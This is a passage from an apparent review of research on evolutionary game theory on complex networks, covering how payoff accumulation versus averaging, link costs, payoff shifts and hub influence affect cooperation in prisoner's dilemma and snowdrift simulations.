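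In 2005, Wu, Xu and Wang tested imitate-the-best only with averaged payoffs. Tomassini and colleagues ran the same rule on the same kind of network, also with all players updating at once. With accumulated payoffs, cooperation was still higher than on regular and random networks. Most of the 2005 collapse in cooperation under this rule must therefore have come from averaging.

Timing made a large difference under imitate-the-best. When players updated one at a time in random order, cooperation was higher and varied far less between runs. Tomassini and colleagues explain this with the example of a defector on the largest hub whose neighbours all cooperate. If everyone updates at once, the neighbours all see the hub's high earnings from the last round and defect in the same step, which can spread defection through the network. If they update one at a time, the hub's earnings shrink with each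 neighbour that copies it, so later neighbours may be less likely to do the same.

Updating players one at a time can preserve some cooperation when a defecting hub's neighbours are also linked to a cooperating hub. Suppose the defecting hub has 20 cooperating neighbours and b = 1.5, so it earns 30. The same neighbours are linked to a second hub, which cooperates and earns 24, 20 of it from them. If all 20 update at once, they all defect. If they take turns, 13 may defect, after which the first hub earns only 10.5 and the second earns 11, so the remaining seven prefer the second. Without a second hub, taking turns would help much less, because a hub with even three cooperating neighbours still earns more than most small players.

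Under proportional imitation the order of turns hardly mattered, as Santos and colleagues had found in 2006. Tomassini and colleagues suggest that the rule's randomness has the same effect as random turns under imitate-the-best, because players who switch only with some probability rarely all switch together. They recommend random turns as more realistic, but returned to simultaneous updating in their tests of averaged payoffs to compare the results with those of 2005.

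Later studies mostly agree about timing. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) describes a rule that ranges from pure imitate-the-best to looser copying. The order of turns made little difference on lattices, but it made a very large difference on scale-free networks with an average degree of 8, especially close to pure imitate-the-best. Grilo and Correia (2011) found that where timing has any influence, taking turns generally helps cooperators. But Roca and colleagues recount an early lattice study in which cooperation disappeared once players stopped updating together, and others in which the effect in the snowdrift game was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

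### Switching the hubs

A network that depends on its hubs should be vulnerable to changes in their strategies. Santos and Pacheco tested this in 2006 by switching the largest hub to defection in a population of cooperators. Tomassini and colleagues instead let each population settle for 10,000 steps, switched a few players who held the majority strategy, and ran the population for another 6,000 steps to see whether it returned to its earlier state. They did this at b = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 and at r = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with 100 runs for each.

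Switching the strategies of a few randomly chosen players had no effect, but making one to five cooperating hubs defect could cause defection to spread widely. With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, about one run in six failed to recover in the prisoner's dilemma, and one in three in the snowdrift game. Under imitate-the-best, about one in ten failed in either game. Some of these runs might have recovered later, since cooperation sometimes came back slowly in the undisturbed simulations.

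With averaged payoffs, switching the strategy of a few hubs had no noticeable effect. This is only modest evidence in favour of averaging. Cooperation was already low in most of those populations, so the test usually meant turning a few defecting hubs into cooperators, and no other players followed them. The result could equally well describe a population that is hard to lift out of defection.

### Against networks without hubs

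Averaging removes either all or only most of the hubs' advantage, depending on the comparison. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, Fu, Liu and Wang varied the inequality of degrees while holding the average degree at about 5. They put 2,001 players on a ring, linked each to its four nearest neighbours, and added 1,000 shortcuts, each with at least one end on a player from a chosen group of hubs. The shortcuts are spread evenly if the group contains everybody, and they all go to a single player if the group contains only that player.

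With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, cooperation was highest with a small group of hubs. A single hub did badly because, if it defected, almost everyone near it followed and no other hub could bring them back to cooperating. With averaged payoffs on the same networks, cooperation at b = 1.1 and b = 1.3 barely changed as the number of hubs rose from one to 2,001. Fu and colleagues conclude that dividing by degree reduces the role of heterogeneity.

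Results on Barabási–Albert networks are less consistent. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on Barabási–Albert scale-free networks*, filled a gap from 2005 by testing averaged payoffs on scale-free networks, random regular networks and lattices of the same size, all with an average degree of 8. They tried several copying rules, with both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. Cooperation was sometimes higher on the scale-free network than on the regular ones and sometimes lower, depending on the copying rule, the type of updating and the temptation b.

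## 2007-2009: Costs per link and constants added to the payoffs

Dividing earnings by degree takes away the hubs' advantage. Charging players for every link does too, even when they still compare their total earnings. In the weak prisoner's dilemma the lowest payoff from a game is 0, so an extra neighbour can add to a player's total but never reduce it. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers in Lausanne and Tokyo found that much of the hubs' success depends on this lowest payoff being 0.

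### Adding a constant to sums and to averages

Adding the same amount g to all four payoffs of a game does not change how much a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the partner does. In a well-mixed population, it does not change the dynamics either, because the replicator equation compares each strategy's payoff with the population average, and both rise by g. Theorists therefore usually fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary only T and S, since any game with R > P can be put in this form by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

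On a network, a player with kᵢ neighbours collects the constant kᵢ times. Its accumulated payoff becomes Πᵢ + g·kᵢ, and the difference between two neighbours becomes

(Πⱼ − Πᵢ) + g(kⱼ − kᵢ).

The extra term is zero if both players have the same degree. Otherwise, whatever strategies they use, it favours the better-connected player when g is positive and the less connected one when g is negative. With averaging, each player's payoff changes by g, so the difference between the two payoffs stays the same.

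Under proportional imitation, adding a constant g to every payoff in the game shifts the chance of copying by g(kⱼ − kᵢ)/(D·max(kᵢ, kⱼ)). Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the two players' numbers of neighbours, and D is the gap between the largest and smallest payoff, which the constant does not change. For a hub with 20 neighbours and a player with two, the shift is 0.9g/D, so a constant half the size of D can move the chance of copying by as much as 45 percentage points. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number does not change the chance of copying.

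In the earlier example, at T = 1.5, the cooperating hub with 20 neighbours earned 10 and the defector with two neighbours earned 1.5. If every game also costs each player h, the hub earns 10 − 20h and the defector 1.5 − 2h, so the hub's lead of 8.5 − 18h disappears near h = 0.47. At h = 0.3 the hub still earns more, 4 against 0.9, but at h = 0.6 it earns −2 against the defector's 0.3 and can now copy the defector. At h = 0.75 it does so in one comparison out of six, the same chance as with averaged payoffs, and at h = 1 in almost one out of three. Averaging only removes the advantage of having many neighbours, whereas a cost per link can turn it into a disadvantage.

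Maciejewski and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 on the grounds that adding a constant κ only changes everyone's baseline fitness. This holds when payoffs are averaged. Fitness in their model is exp(δ × payoff), so a constant added once per player multiplies every fitness by the same factor, e^(δκ), and does not affect who wins. When payoffs accumulate, a constant in the payoff table is added once per link, so it multiplies the fitness of a player with k neighbours by e^(δκk), which is larger for hubs. Roca and colleagues point out in a footnote to their review that shifting the payoffs is harmless only if all players have the same degree.

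### Shifted games in simulations

Tomassini and colleagues derived the extra term in 2007, although their printed formula drops the constant from the last step. They then shifted the payoffs of the weak prisoner's dilemma on Barabási-Albert networks, using accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. Subtracting 1 from every payoff lowered cooperation. Adding 5 produced high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others.

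Both results follow from the arithmetic. After the subtraction, R = 0 and S = P = −1, so a cooperator earns nothing from neighbours that cooperate and loses 1 for each neighbour that defects. A cooperating hub can therefore never earn more than zero, and at the start of a run, when half its neighbours defect, it earns far less.

Adding 5 to every payoff makes each game worth between 5 and 5 + b. With b = 1.5, a player earns more than any of its neighbours, whatever anyone plays, if each of them has less than about three-quarters as many links as it does. Such a player never changes strategy. The largest hub is often in that position, and its strategy was assigned at random, which probably explains why the runs split. A defecting hub also no longer loses its advantage when its neighbours copy it. With 20 defecting neighbours it still earns 100, while a neighbour with three links earns at most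 19.5.

Shifts this large also break the copying formula, because dividing by D·max(kᵢ, kⱼ) keeps the probability at or below 1 only if zero lies between the lowest and highest payoffs. A player with two links earning 13 would copy a hub earning 100 with probability 87/30, so in a simulation it would always copy the hub when comparing itself with it. The denominator that Luthi and colleagues proposed in 2009 avoids this problem.

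They also tested smaller shifts, in the snowdrift game. The unshifted version had R = 1 and P = 0, with T between 1 and 2 and S between 0 and 1. A second version added 1 to every payoff, and a third subtracted 1. They ran all three on square lattices, Erdős-Rényi networks and Barabási-Albert networks, each with 4,900 players and an average degree of 4. Players updated one at a time.

Shifting the payoffs markedly changed cooperation on the Barabási-Albert networks. With 1 subtracted, these networks produced less cooperation than the lattices. With 1 added, they did not produce much more than the Erdős-Rényi networks, and results varied widely between runs. Luthi and colleagues report the same sensitivity in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. With averaged payoffs, the shift made no difference in any of the games.

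These results limit what the 2006 maps by Santos and colleagues can show. The maps fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary T and S. This covers every social dilemma on a regular network, but on a scale-free network with accumulated payoffs it covers only one slice of a space with three free parameters, where two defectors who play each other both get a payoff of zero.

### What happens when links cost something

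Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, treated the constant as the cost of maintaining a contact. Each player loses h for every neighbour it plays with, whether it cooperates or defects. This changes the payoffs of the weak prisoner's dilemma from R = 1, T and S = P = 0 to R = 1 − h, T − h and S = P = −h. A negative h represents a gift to everyone who takes part.

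Masuda compared Barabási-Albert networks of 5,000 players and an average degree of 8 with random regular networks of the same size, on which everyone has exactly 8 neighbours. Half the players cooperated at the start. Players summed their payoffs and all updated at once, copying one another by the same rule as in the 2005 work. Masuda ran five starting arrangements on each of five networks, each for 5,000 generations, and averaged the share of cooperators over the last 200.

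On the random regular networks, the cost made no difference, as the algebra requires. On the scale-free networks there were three ranges:

| Cost per link | Who earns more | Cooperation on scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| h below about 0.24 | players with many neighbours | well above the regular networks, as in 2005 |
| h from about 0.24 to 2 | players with few neighbours | the gain shrinks and then disappears |
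| h above about 2 | players with few neighbours, by a wide margin | stuck near the starting share |

The boundary at h = 0.24 was sharp. Masuda plotted earnings against degree at T = 1.5 for seven values of h from 0 to 0.5. Up to h = 0.23, earnings rose in proportion to the number of neighbours, and from h = 0.24 they fell as the number of neighbours rose. Below the boundary, players with few neighbours changed strategy most often, because they followed the hubs. Above it, the hubs changed most often. The change from the middle range of h to the high one was gradual.

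Some of the gain remained above h = 0.24. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators than regular ones for T between 1 and 1.4, and at h = 0.6 for T between 1 and 1.1. At h = 1 the gain was gone. So the cost that cancels the hubs' advantage is higher when the temptation is lower.

### Why hubs lose their lead

In the opening rounds of a simulation, the cost per link h works against cooperating hubs. If half of everyone's neighbours cooperate and T = 1.5, a cooperator with k′ neighbours earns k′(0.5 − h) on average and a defector with k neighbours earns k(0.75 − h). To earn more than the defector, the cooperator needs over 1.5 times as many neighbours without a cost, about twice as many at h = 0.24 and 3.5 times as many at h = 0.4. Between h = 0.5 and h = 0.75, the cooperator makes a loss and the defector does not, however many neighbours each has. Above 0.75 both make a loss,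 and the cooperator loses less only if it has far fewer neighbours than the defector, less than half as many at h = 1.

These figures do not explain why the change comes as early as 0.24, since many hubs have more than twice as many neighbours as the players around them. The likely reason is the early dip in cooperation that Tomassini and colleagues saw in their runs. If a share x of players cooperate and are spread at random, the average payoff per game at T = 1.5 is x(1.5 − 0.5x) before the cost, or 0.625 when half the players cooperate and 0.24 when only 17% do. If cooperation falls that far before the cooperating hubs' neighbours have copied them, a typical link costs more than it brings in, and hubs are no longer worth copying when the recovery should begin.

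A defecting hub also loses h on every link once its neighbours have copied it, and it soon copies a neighbour that has fewer links and so has lost less. But stable cooperating hubs had protected cooperation, and in the middle range neither cooperating nor defecting hubs keep their strategy for long. Cooperation there depends mostly on the payoffs of the game itself, as it does on a regular network.

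### The apparent gain at high cost

At h = 2 or more, Masuda's scale-free networks again had more cooperators than the regular ones when T was above 1, but only because the simulations were stopped too early. With such costs almost every game makes a loss, so players with few neighbours do best because they play the fewest games, and they rarely see a neighbour worth copying. At h = 3 and T = 1.5, a player with 4 links, the smallest number in these networks, loses at most 12, while a neighbour with 9 links loses at least 13.5, even if it exploits a cooperator on every link.

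Small players therefore keep their initial strategies, and since most players are small, the share of cooperators stays close to the initial 50% whatever the temptation. Masuda found small players who had not changed strategy after more than 300,000 generations, 60 times the length of the standard run. Defectors survived for the same reason in games with T below 1 and S above 0, where cooperating is the better choice against any partner. Masuda expects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to fall below the measured level if the simulation runs long enough, so the scale-free networks have no real advantage in this range.

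The three ranges also appeared in the donation game, so they do not depend on the weak version's S = 0. In the snowdrift game, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only when h was close to zero or negative. This advantage disappeared at about h = 1, although cooperation fell less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Masuda also tested Erdős-Rényi networks and scale-free networks built without preferential attachment. These helped cooperation somewhat less than Barabási-Albert networks at low cost, and not at all at higher costs.

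Players in this model cannot refuse to play. This matters most at high cost, when anyone who could refuse would cut every link. Masuda mentions environmental problems and political conflicts as situations where people have to take part and can only get the least bad outcome. If players have a choice, a cost can help cooperators. In the public goods games of *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions*, players can join either a group that charges for entry or a free one, and defectors mostly choose the free group. Cooperators in the costly group then mostly play with each other and can earn more despite the fee.

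### Subtracting what a player can guarantee itself

Luthi and colleagues saw the effect of a constant as a flaw in the method. They wanted a payoff that lets a player gain from having many neighbours but, like the average, gives the same outcome when a constant is added. They also objected that averaging leaves hubs extremely vulnerable to a defector with a single link.

Their solution is to subtract a guaranteed payoff, G, from each game before summing:

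Πᵢ = Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − G).

G is the most a player can be sure of getting whatever its partner does. It equals P in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where a player secures it by defecting, and S in the snowdrift game, where a player secures it by cooperating. Adding g to every payoff also raises G by g, so the two cancel in every term of the sum.

The prisoner's dilemma simulations fixed R = 1 and S = 0 and varied T from 1 to 2 and P from 0 to 1. On Barabási-Albert networks, cooperation was lower than with accumulated payoffs but much higher than with averaged payoffs. Results for the stag hunt were similar. Cooperation was also higher on the scale-free networks than on Erdős-Rényi ones, so differences in degree still helped cooperation. Repeating the snowdrift simulations with 2,450 and 9,800 players made no qualitative difference, and neither did starting with 30% or 70% cooperators.

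The hub and the small defector show why the new payoff gives results in between. Here T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0 and P is above zero, so the defector also earns P from its defecting neighbour. The table gives the hub's score first and the defector's second.

| | Accumulated | Guaranteed payoff subtracted | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of player i | Πᵢ | Πᵢ − G·kᵢ | Πᵢ/kᵢ |
| At P = 0.2 | 10 and 1.7 | 6 and 1.3 | 0.5 and 0.85 |
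| At P = 0.6 | 10 and 2.1 | −2 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 1.05 |
| Effect of a constant added to every payoff | helps hubs if positive, hurts them if negative | none | none |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks | highest | intermediate | lowest |

With accumulated payoffs the defector copies the hub at every P below 1, and with averaged payoffs the hub copies the defector. If the guaranteed payoff P is subtracted from each game, the hub has a higher payoff than the defector until P reaches about 0.45 and a lower one after that. The subtraction has the same effect as a cost of P per link, so a high P removes the hub's advantage just as a high h does in Masuda's model.

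In the weak prisoner's dilemma and the donation game, P = 0, so nothing is subtracted. The new payoff equals the accumulated one, and the high cooperation found in 2005 remains. The subtraction also cancels any participation cost. In Masuda's game the guaranteed payoff is −h, and subtracting it restores the game without a cost, so hubs lead however high the cost per link is. Removing the constant makes sense only if it is an arbitrary result of how the payoffs are written.

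When some players take part in two games a round and others in a hundred, adding a constant to every payoff changes the value of having more links, because zero on the payoff scale is what a player gets from a link it does not have. Luthi and colleagues argue that evolutionary game theory requires results to be unaffected by such a constant, but that requirement comes from models in which everyone plays equally often. Masuda's approach of treating the constant as a third parameter seems better, because the cost of a link can then be set from the situation the model describes.

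Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *Games on graphs*, objected to all of these ways of counting because a player with k neighbours still plays k games a round. They had each player meet one randomly chosen neighbour per round and compare the payoff from that single game. Adding a constant to the payoffs then raises every player's score equally and doesn't affect the comparisons, although a hub still has as many neighbours who might copy it.

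They compared a single random game with averaging over all neighbours on two lattices, a small-world network and a Barabási-Albert network, each with 2,601 players. They used five copying rules and starting shares of 20% and 80% cooperators. The two methods have the same expected payoff, but the final levels of cooperation clearly differed. On the lattice with four neighbours, the single game led to more cooperation under imitate-the-best and under a rule that favours higher-scoring neighbours in proportion to their payoff advantage. Results with single games also varied much less across networks, copying rules and starting shares than results with averaged payoffs.

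### A sudden fall at a critical cost

Bartosz Sułkowski studied link costs before Masuda, in a 2005 bachelor's thesis at the University of Warsaw. That work later grew into Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024), *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, submitted in 2023. The paper also sums payoffs over all neighbours, so it does not address averaging. It uses a different copying rule, in which a random player takes the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours, and with probability 0.001 adopts the opposite strategy by mistake.

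With 10,000 players on Barabási-Albert networks, nearly everyone cooperated when the cost per link, h, was low. As h rose, cooperation dropped abruptly to a state in which cooperators and defectors coexisted. At T = 1.5, the drop occurred near h = 0.46. In a run at h = 0.46 with an average degree of 12, the population moved back and forth between the two states, whereas it stayed almost fully cooperative at h = 0.40 and mixed at h = 0.48. Cooperation did not drop abruptly on Erdős-Rényi networks, which had more cooperators than the Barabási-Albert networks above the critical cost. Raising P above zero lowered the critical cost.

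Miękisz and colleagues estimate the critical cost by imagining a single defector in a population of cooperators. With an average number of neighbours ⟨k⟩, it earns ⟨k⟩(T − h). Its neighbours typically have more links than it does, because well-connected players are neighbours of many others. If a typical neighbour has κ links, one of them to the defector, it earns (κ − 1)(1 − h) − h. The two are equal when

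h = (κ − T⟨k⟩ − 1)/(κ − ⟨k⟩).

For 10,000 players and an average degree of 8, κ is about 18.4, which gives a critical cost of 0.52 at T = 1.5 and 0.21 at T = 1.9. Miękisz and colleagues consider this a good match to their simulations and call for a more rigorous analysis. At an average degree of 12, the formula gives 0.55 at T = 1.5, compared with the 0.46 at which the population switched back and forth, so the formula is only a rough guide.

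The critical cost of 0.46 is also about twice Masuda's boundary of 0.24 at the same temptation. The copying rule probably accounts for much of the difference. When players always copy their best neighbour, the players with few links around a cooperating hub copy it at their first turn, and the hub's earnings rise before the cost can erode them. It is a coincidence that 0.46 is close to the 0.47 in the hub-and-defector example, since that example describes one pair of players.

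The follow-up, *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025), returns to comparisons with one random neighbour. It uses the Fermi rule with β = 100, at which players almost never copy someone who earned less. Payoffs are again summed, the average degree is 4, and each setting has 1,000 runs. At T = 1.1 the critical cost was about 0.58, in line with the limit of about 0.6 that Masuda found at that temptation. A pair approximation, a set of equations that track only the share of cooperators and the share of links between two cooperators, also showed the drop in cooperation. There, nearly everyone cooperated at h = 0.5901 and nearly everyone defected at h = 0.5902.

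Near the critical cost, the population switches between almost full cooperation and a mixed state because of the hubs. A cooperating hub occasionally defects by mistake, its neighbours copy it because it earns so much, and cooperation falls across the network until enough hubs cooperate again. The range of costs over which this happens narrows as the population grows. In these simulations, the time between switches did not grow with the number of players, so an infinite population would not have two permanent states. A magnet can similarly flip between two directions, but the time between flips grows with its size, so a very large magnet stays in one state.

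## 2008: Which players are copied as payoffs are normalised

By 2007, several groups had found that cooperation falls when players compare average earnings, but they had mostly just counted the remaining cooperators. In a 2008 study, Szolnoki and colleagues also recorded who copied whom. They found that cooperators kept taking over the hubs even when payoffs were almost fully averaged, but lost them again too often for cooperation to spread.

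### A second path from sums to averages

Tomassini and colleagues had moved between the two ways of counting by dividing the sum by a power of the degree. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku instead mixed the sum and the average:

P̄ᵢ = αΠᵢ + (1 − α)Πᵢ/kᵢ, with α between 0 and 1.

This gives accumulated payoffs at α = 1 and averaged payoffs at α = 0. The formula can also be written as (Πᵢ/kᵢ)(1 + α(kᵢ − 1)), which is the average payoff times a factor that grows with the number of neighbours. At α = 0.01, this factor doubles the score of a player with 101 neighbours but adds only 1% to the score of a player with two.

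The game was the weak prisoner's dilemma with b between 1 and 2, on Barabási-Albert networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players with an average degree of 4. Players updated one at a time. A random player x compared itself with a random neighbour y and, if y had the higher score, copied it with probability

(P̄ᵧ − P̄ₓ) / (b(1 − α) + αb·max(kₓ, kᵧ)).

This becomes the usual rule for accumulated payoffs at α = 1 and for averaged payoffs at α = 0. Szolnoki and colleagues ran each setting on 10 to 30 networks, letting each population settle for 20,000 to 100,000 steps and then recording it for twice as long.

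At α = 1, cooperators dominated over the whole range of b. At α = 0, they almost died out above b = 1.2, much as in earlier results on regular networks. For α between 0 and 1, at every b, cooperation fell continuously as α fell.

In the earlier example of the hub with 20 links and the defector with two, again at b = 1.5, the hub needs only a small part of the summed payoff.

| α | Hub's score | Defector's score | Who copies whom | Chance of copying when they compare |
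|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | the defector copies the hub | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.83 | the defector copies the hub | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.76 | the hub copies the defector | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | the hub copies the defector | 0.17 |

The hub leads until α drops to about 0.03. A hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperating, leads until α is about 0.005.

### Cooperators on the hubs

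To see where the cooperators were in the network, Szolnoki and colleagues divided cooperators' share of the link ends by their share of the players. This ratio, which they call χ, equals the average degree of cooperators divided by the average degree of all players. If a fifth of the players cooperate and hold two-fifths of the link ends, χ is 2, so cooperators have on average twice as many links as the average player.

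At b = 1.5, χ necessarily stayed close to 1 while nearly everyone cooperated. When α fell and cooperation declined, χ rose, so the remaining cooperators occupied better-connected nodes. It returned to 1 only when defectors had taken over most of the network, including the hubs.

Because an average could hide many players with a medium number of links, Szolnoki and colleagues also sorted players into three classes by degree, each covering an equal range on a logarithmic scale. As α fell towards 0, cooperation fell first among players with few links, then among those with a medium number, and lasted longest among those with the most.

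The hubs can all cooperate in a population that appears to be defecting, because there are too few of them to affect the overall figure much. If degrees run from 2 to 200, the classes divide at about 9 and 43. The standard formula for these networks then puts roughly 95% of players in the lowest class and 0.3% in the highest, or about 30 players out of 10,000.

### Which way strategies travel

Szolnoki and colleagues then measured how often players of each degree adopted a neighbour's strategy and how often a neighbour adopted theirs, at b = 1.5 and four values of α.

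With accumulated payoffs, players with medium or high degree almost never changed strategy and only passed it on to players with fewer links. This fits the permanent cooperators that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues had found on the hubs. Strategies still flowed from high-degree to low-degree players at every α above 0 that Szolnoki and colleagues show. At α = 0 the flow reversed, and only players with few links passed on their strategies. These players reach the highest average payoff most easily, because a defector with two links needs only two cooperating neighbours to do so.

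The reversal cannot happen only at α = 0 in a finite network. If the largest hub has 200 links, an α of 0.0001 changes its score by 2%, and the population should behave almost exactly as it does with averaged payoffs. The change must take place in a narrow range near zero, at values of α too small to show up in the four measured cases. That range should shrink as the network grows, because larger Barabási-Albert networks have larger hubs. The measurement at α = 0 also comes from a population with hardly any cooperators, since b = 1.5 is well above 1.2. It may not describe a population with averaged payoffs at b = 1.1, where more cooperators survive.

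At small α, cooperators still held the hubs most of the time, but hubs changed strategy far more often than at larger α, too often to win over their neighbours and keep them. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperation suffers mainly because cooperators fail to keep the hubs, rather than because they fail to reach them. This differs from the simplest explanation, that averaging removes the hubs' high earnings and cooperators therefore do no better on hubs than anywhere else.

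Total copying was highest at intermediate α. It roughly followed the product of the shares of cooperators and defectors, which peaks when the two are equally common. Copying therefore never stops in a partly cooperative population in this model, and a snapshot of the hubs gives little idea of how long each one stays cooperative.

These results describe populations that had settled after starting with a random half of the players cooperating. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* later found that players with few links also matter much more under averaged payoffs when cooperators start out rare.

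### Influence without higher earnings

When payoffs are accumulated, hubs earn more, and as a result their neighbours copy them while the hubs rarely copy anyone. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008), in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, separated these two advantages by averaging all payoffs and making some players easier to copy than others. Szolnoki and Szabó had already done this on lattices in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2007).

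The copying rule was the Fermi rule with an extra factor for the player being copied:

wᵧ / (1 + exp((Pₓ − Pᵧ)/K)),

where x is the player who may copy y, the payoffs P are averages, and K is the noise. At the start of each run, a randomly chosen share ν of the players received a factor w below 1, and the others had w = 1. Cooperators and defectors were equally likely to get the low factor, and players kept theirs for the whole run. If every player has the same low factor, the final state is the same as without it and only takes longer to reach. Any effect therefore comes from differences between players.

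Szolnoki and colleagues first studied networks in which everyone had four neighbours, starting from a square lattice and rewiring a fraction of the links without changing anyone's degree. At b = 1.14 and K = 0.08, cooperators died out on the plain lattice when all players were equally easy to copy. With 60% of the players restricted and more than half the links rewired, about 45% of the population cooperated. Cooperation was highest when about 60% of players were restricted, however many links were rewired. At a lower temptation, b = 1.02, and with a sufficiently low w, defectors disappeared for a middle range of ν.

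On Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 4 and K = 0.1, the limits were as follows.

| Payoffs | How readily neighbours copy a player | Cooperators survive |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | equally for all | up to b = 1.09 |
| Averaged | less readily for a random half | up to about b = 1.26 |
| Averaged | in proportion to its degree | over the whole range to b = 2 |
| Accumulated | equally for all | over the whole range, in larger numbers |

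In the second row, the influential players were a random half of the population, and most of them had few links. Even this was enough for full cooperation at b = 1.04, where cooperation without restrictions was fairly low. In the third row, w was a player's degree divided by the largest degree in the network, so the hubs were the influential players.

Influence can thus produce most of the effect that high earnings have on cooperation under accumulated payoffs, although cooperation was still higher when players compared their totals. High earnings may matter mainly because they make a player influential and hard to influence.

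With averaged payoffs, K = 0.1 and equal influence, the hub compares itself with one of its ten defecting neighbours on half its turns and copies that neighbour in 92% of those comparisons, so it defects after about two turns. A small defector copies the hub in 8% of comparisons, or on one turn in 26. If influence is instead proportional to degree and the network's largest hub has 200 links, w is 0.01 for the small defector and 0.1 for this hub. The hub then switches on about one turn in 216 and each small defector on one turn in 264. The hub still has the lower average at first, but by the time it is likely to switch, more than half of the ten defectors will have copied it, and its average will have risen well before that.

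Szolnoki and colleagues looked for the same process in the simulations by comparing the share of cooperators among the most influential players with the share in the whole population. In all four models they plotted, including the one with accumulated payoffs, the share was higher among influential players whenever both strategies were present. An influential defector earns less when its neighbours copy it, even if its payoff is averaged over them, just as a defecting hub does under accumulated payoffs.

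The process requires influential players to have few links with one another. Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008), in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, varied those links on a square lattice by letting influential players link temporarily to distant influential players with probability p. Cooperation survived at every temptation, but only very small values of p gave the best results, and the share of influential players that worked best fell as the temptation rose. Links between hubs have a similar effect under accumulated payoffs, where having too few or too many reduces cooperation.

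### Who chooses whom

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó describe the copying step in two ways. When they introduce the rule, a player picks a neighbour and may pass its own strategy to that neighbour. In their account of the simulation, a random player picks a neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The two versions are equivalent on a regular network but differ greatly on a scale-free one, even before payoffs are considered.

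Suppose a hub has 20 links and one of its neighbours has two. If the copier chooses whom to copy, the neighbour picks the hub on half its turns and the hub picks the neighbour on one turn in 20, so the hub's strategy has ten times as many chances to spread to the neighbour as the neighbour's has to spread to the hub. Influence proportional to degree raises this ratio to 100. If the player being copied chooses who copies it, the hub's strategy has only a tenth as many chances as the neighbour's, and influence proportional to degree makes the two directions equal.

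Szolnoki and colleagues remark that their rule lets strategies cross each link with the same probability in both directions, which is true only in the second case. If they ran the simulations that way, removing a handicap on hubs was enough to restore cooperation, without giving hubs any special influence.

The result also holds in later work with a clearer rule, where the copier chooses. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Collective influence in evolutionary social dilemmas*, simulated 200,000 players with averaged payoffs and a version of proportional imitation in which a random player considers copying a random neighbour. Cooperation fell as soon as the temptation to defect exceeded 1 when all players had equal influence, but it stayed high and declined only at large temptations when influence was proportional to degree.

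They then tried a measure of influence that also counts the links of a player's neighbours. It takes a player's degree minus one and multiplies it by the sum of the same quantity over all players a given number of steps away. At a distance of one step, a player with five neighbours that have 50 links each scores 4 × 245 = 980, and a player with 20 neighbours that have two links each scores 19 × 20 = 380. Plain degree gave the most cooperation up to a temptation of 1.5. Above that, the new measure gave more, and with it most players still cooperated at a temptation of 4.

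The gain made cooperation depend on fewer players. When Szolnoki and Perc stopped the most influential 2% of players from passing on their strategies, cooperation hardly fell if influence followed degree, because other well-connected players took over. It fell much more if influence followed the one-step measure, which leaves ordinary players with very little influence.

### Other ways to favour hubs

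Some earlier and later models also used averaged payoffs but gave hubs influence by other means. In *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues made players more likely to consider copying neighbours with more links. They used Barabási-Albert networks of 5,000 players and the Fermi rule. As this preference strengthened, cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma rose and then fell. At high b, a preference for neighbours with few links produced more cooperation. Very strong hub influence also made cooperation unstable, since a single hub changing strategy could cause a sudden rise or fall across the network.

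Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Social hierarchy promotes the cooperation prevalence*, gave each player a social rank and had players overrate the payoffs of higher-ranking neighbours and underrate those of lower-ranking ones. On a Barabási-Albert network of about a million players, compared with no ranks, cooperation rose most when the hubs ranked highest, rose somewhat when ranks were random, and fell when the players with few links ranked highest. With accumulated payoffs, ranks made less difference because cooperation was already high.

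Liang and colleagues say that without ranks, hubs with averaged payoffs are unlikely to be cooperators, which seems to contradict Szolnoki, Perc and Danku. The curve they cite, at b = 1.35, comes from runs in which hubs had high ranks, so it is weak evidence about a network without ranks. The 2008 finding is also about payoffs that are almost averaged, and at b = 1.35 full averaging leaves few cooperators anywhere.

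If averaging harms cooperation because hubs change strategy too often, making hubs change less often should help, even with nothing else altered. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, tested this in the donation game with averaged payoffs and weak selection, on networks of about 100 players with an average degree of 6. When all players updated equally often, the scale-free network needed the highest b/c for selection to favour cooperation, and the lattice the lowest. When each player updated at a rate of 1/k, the order reversed, and the scale-free network needed a b/c below 6. When players with more links updated more often, scale-free networks did even worse than with equal rates.

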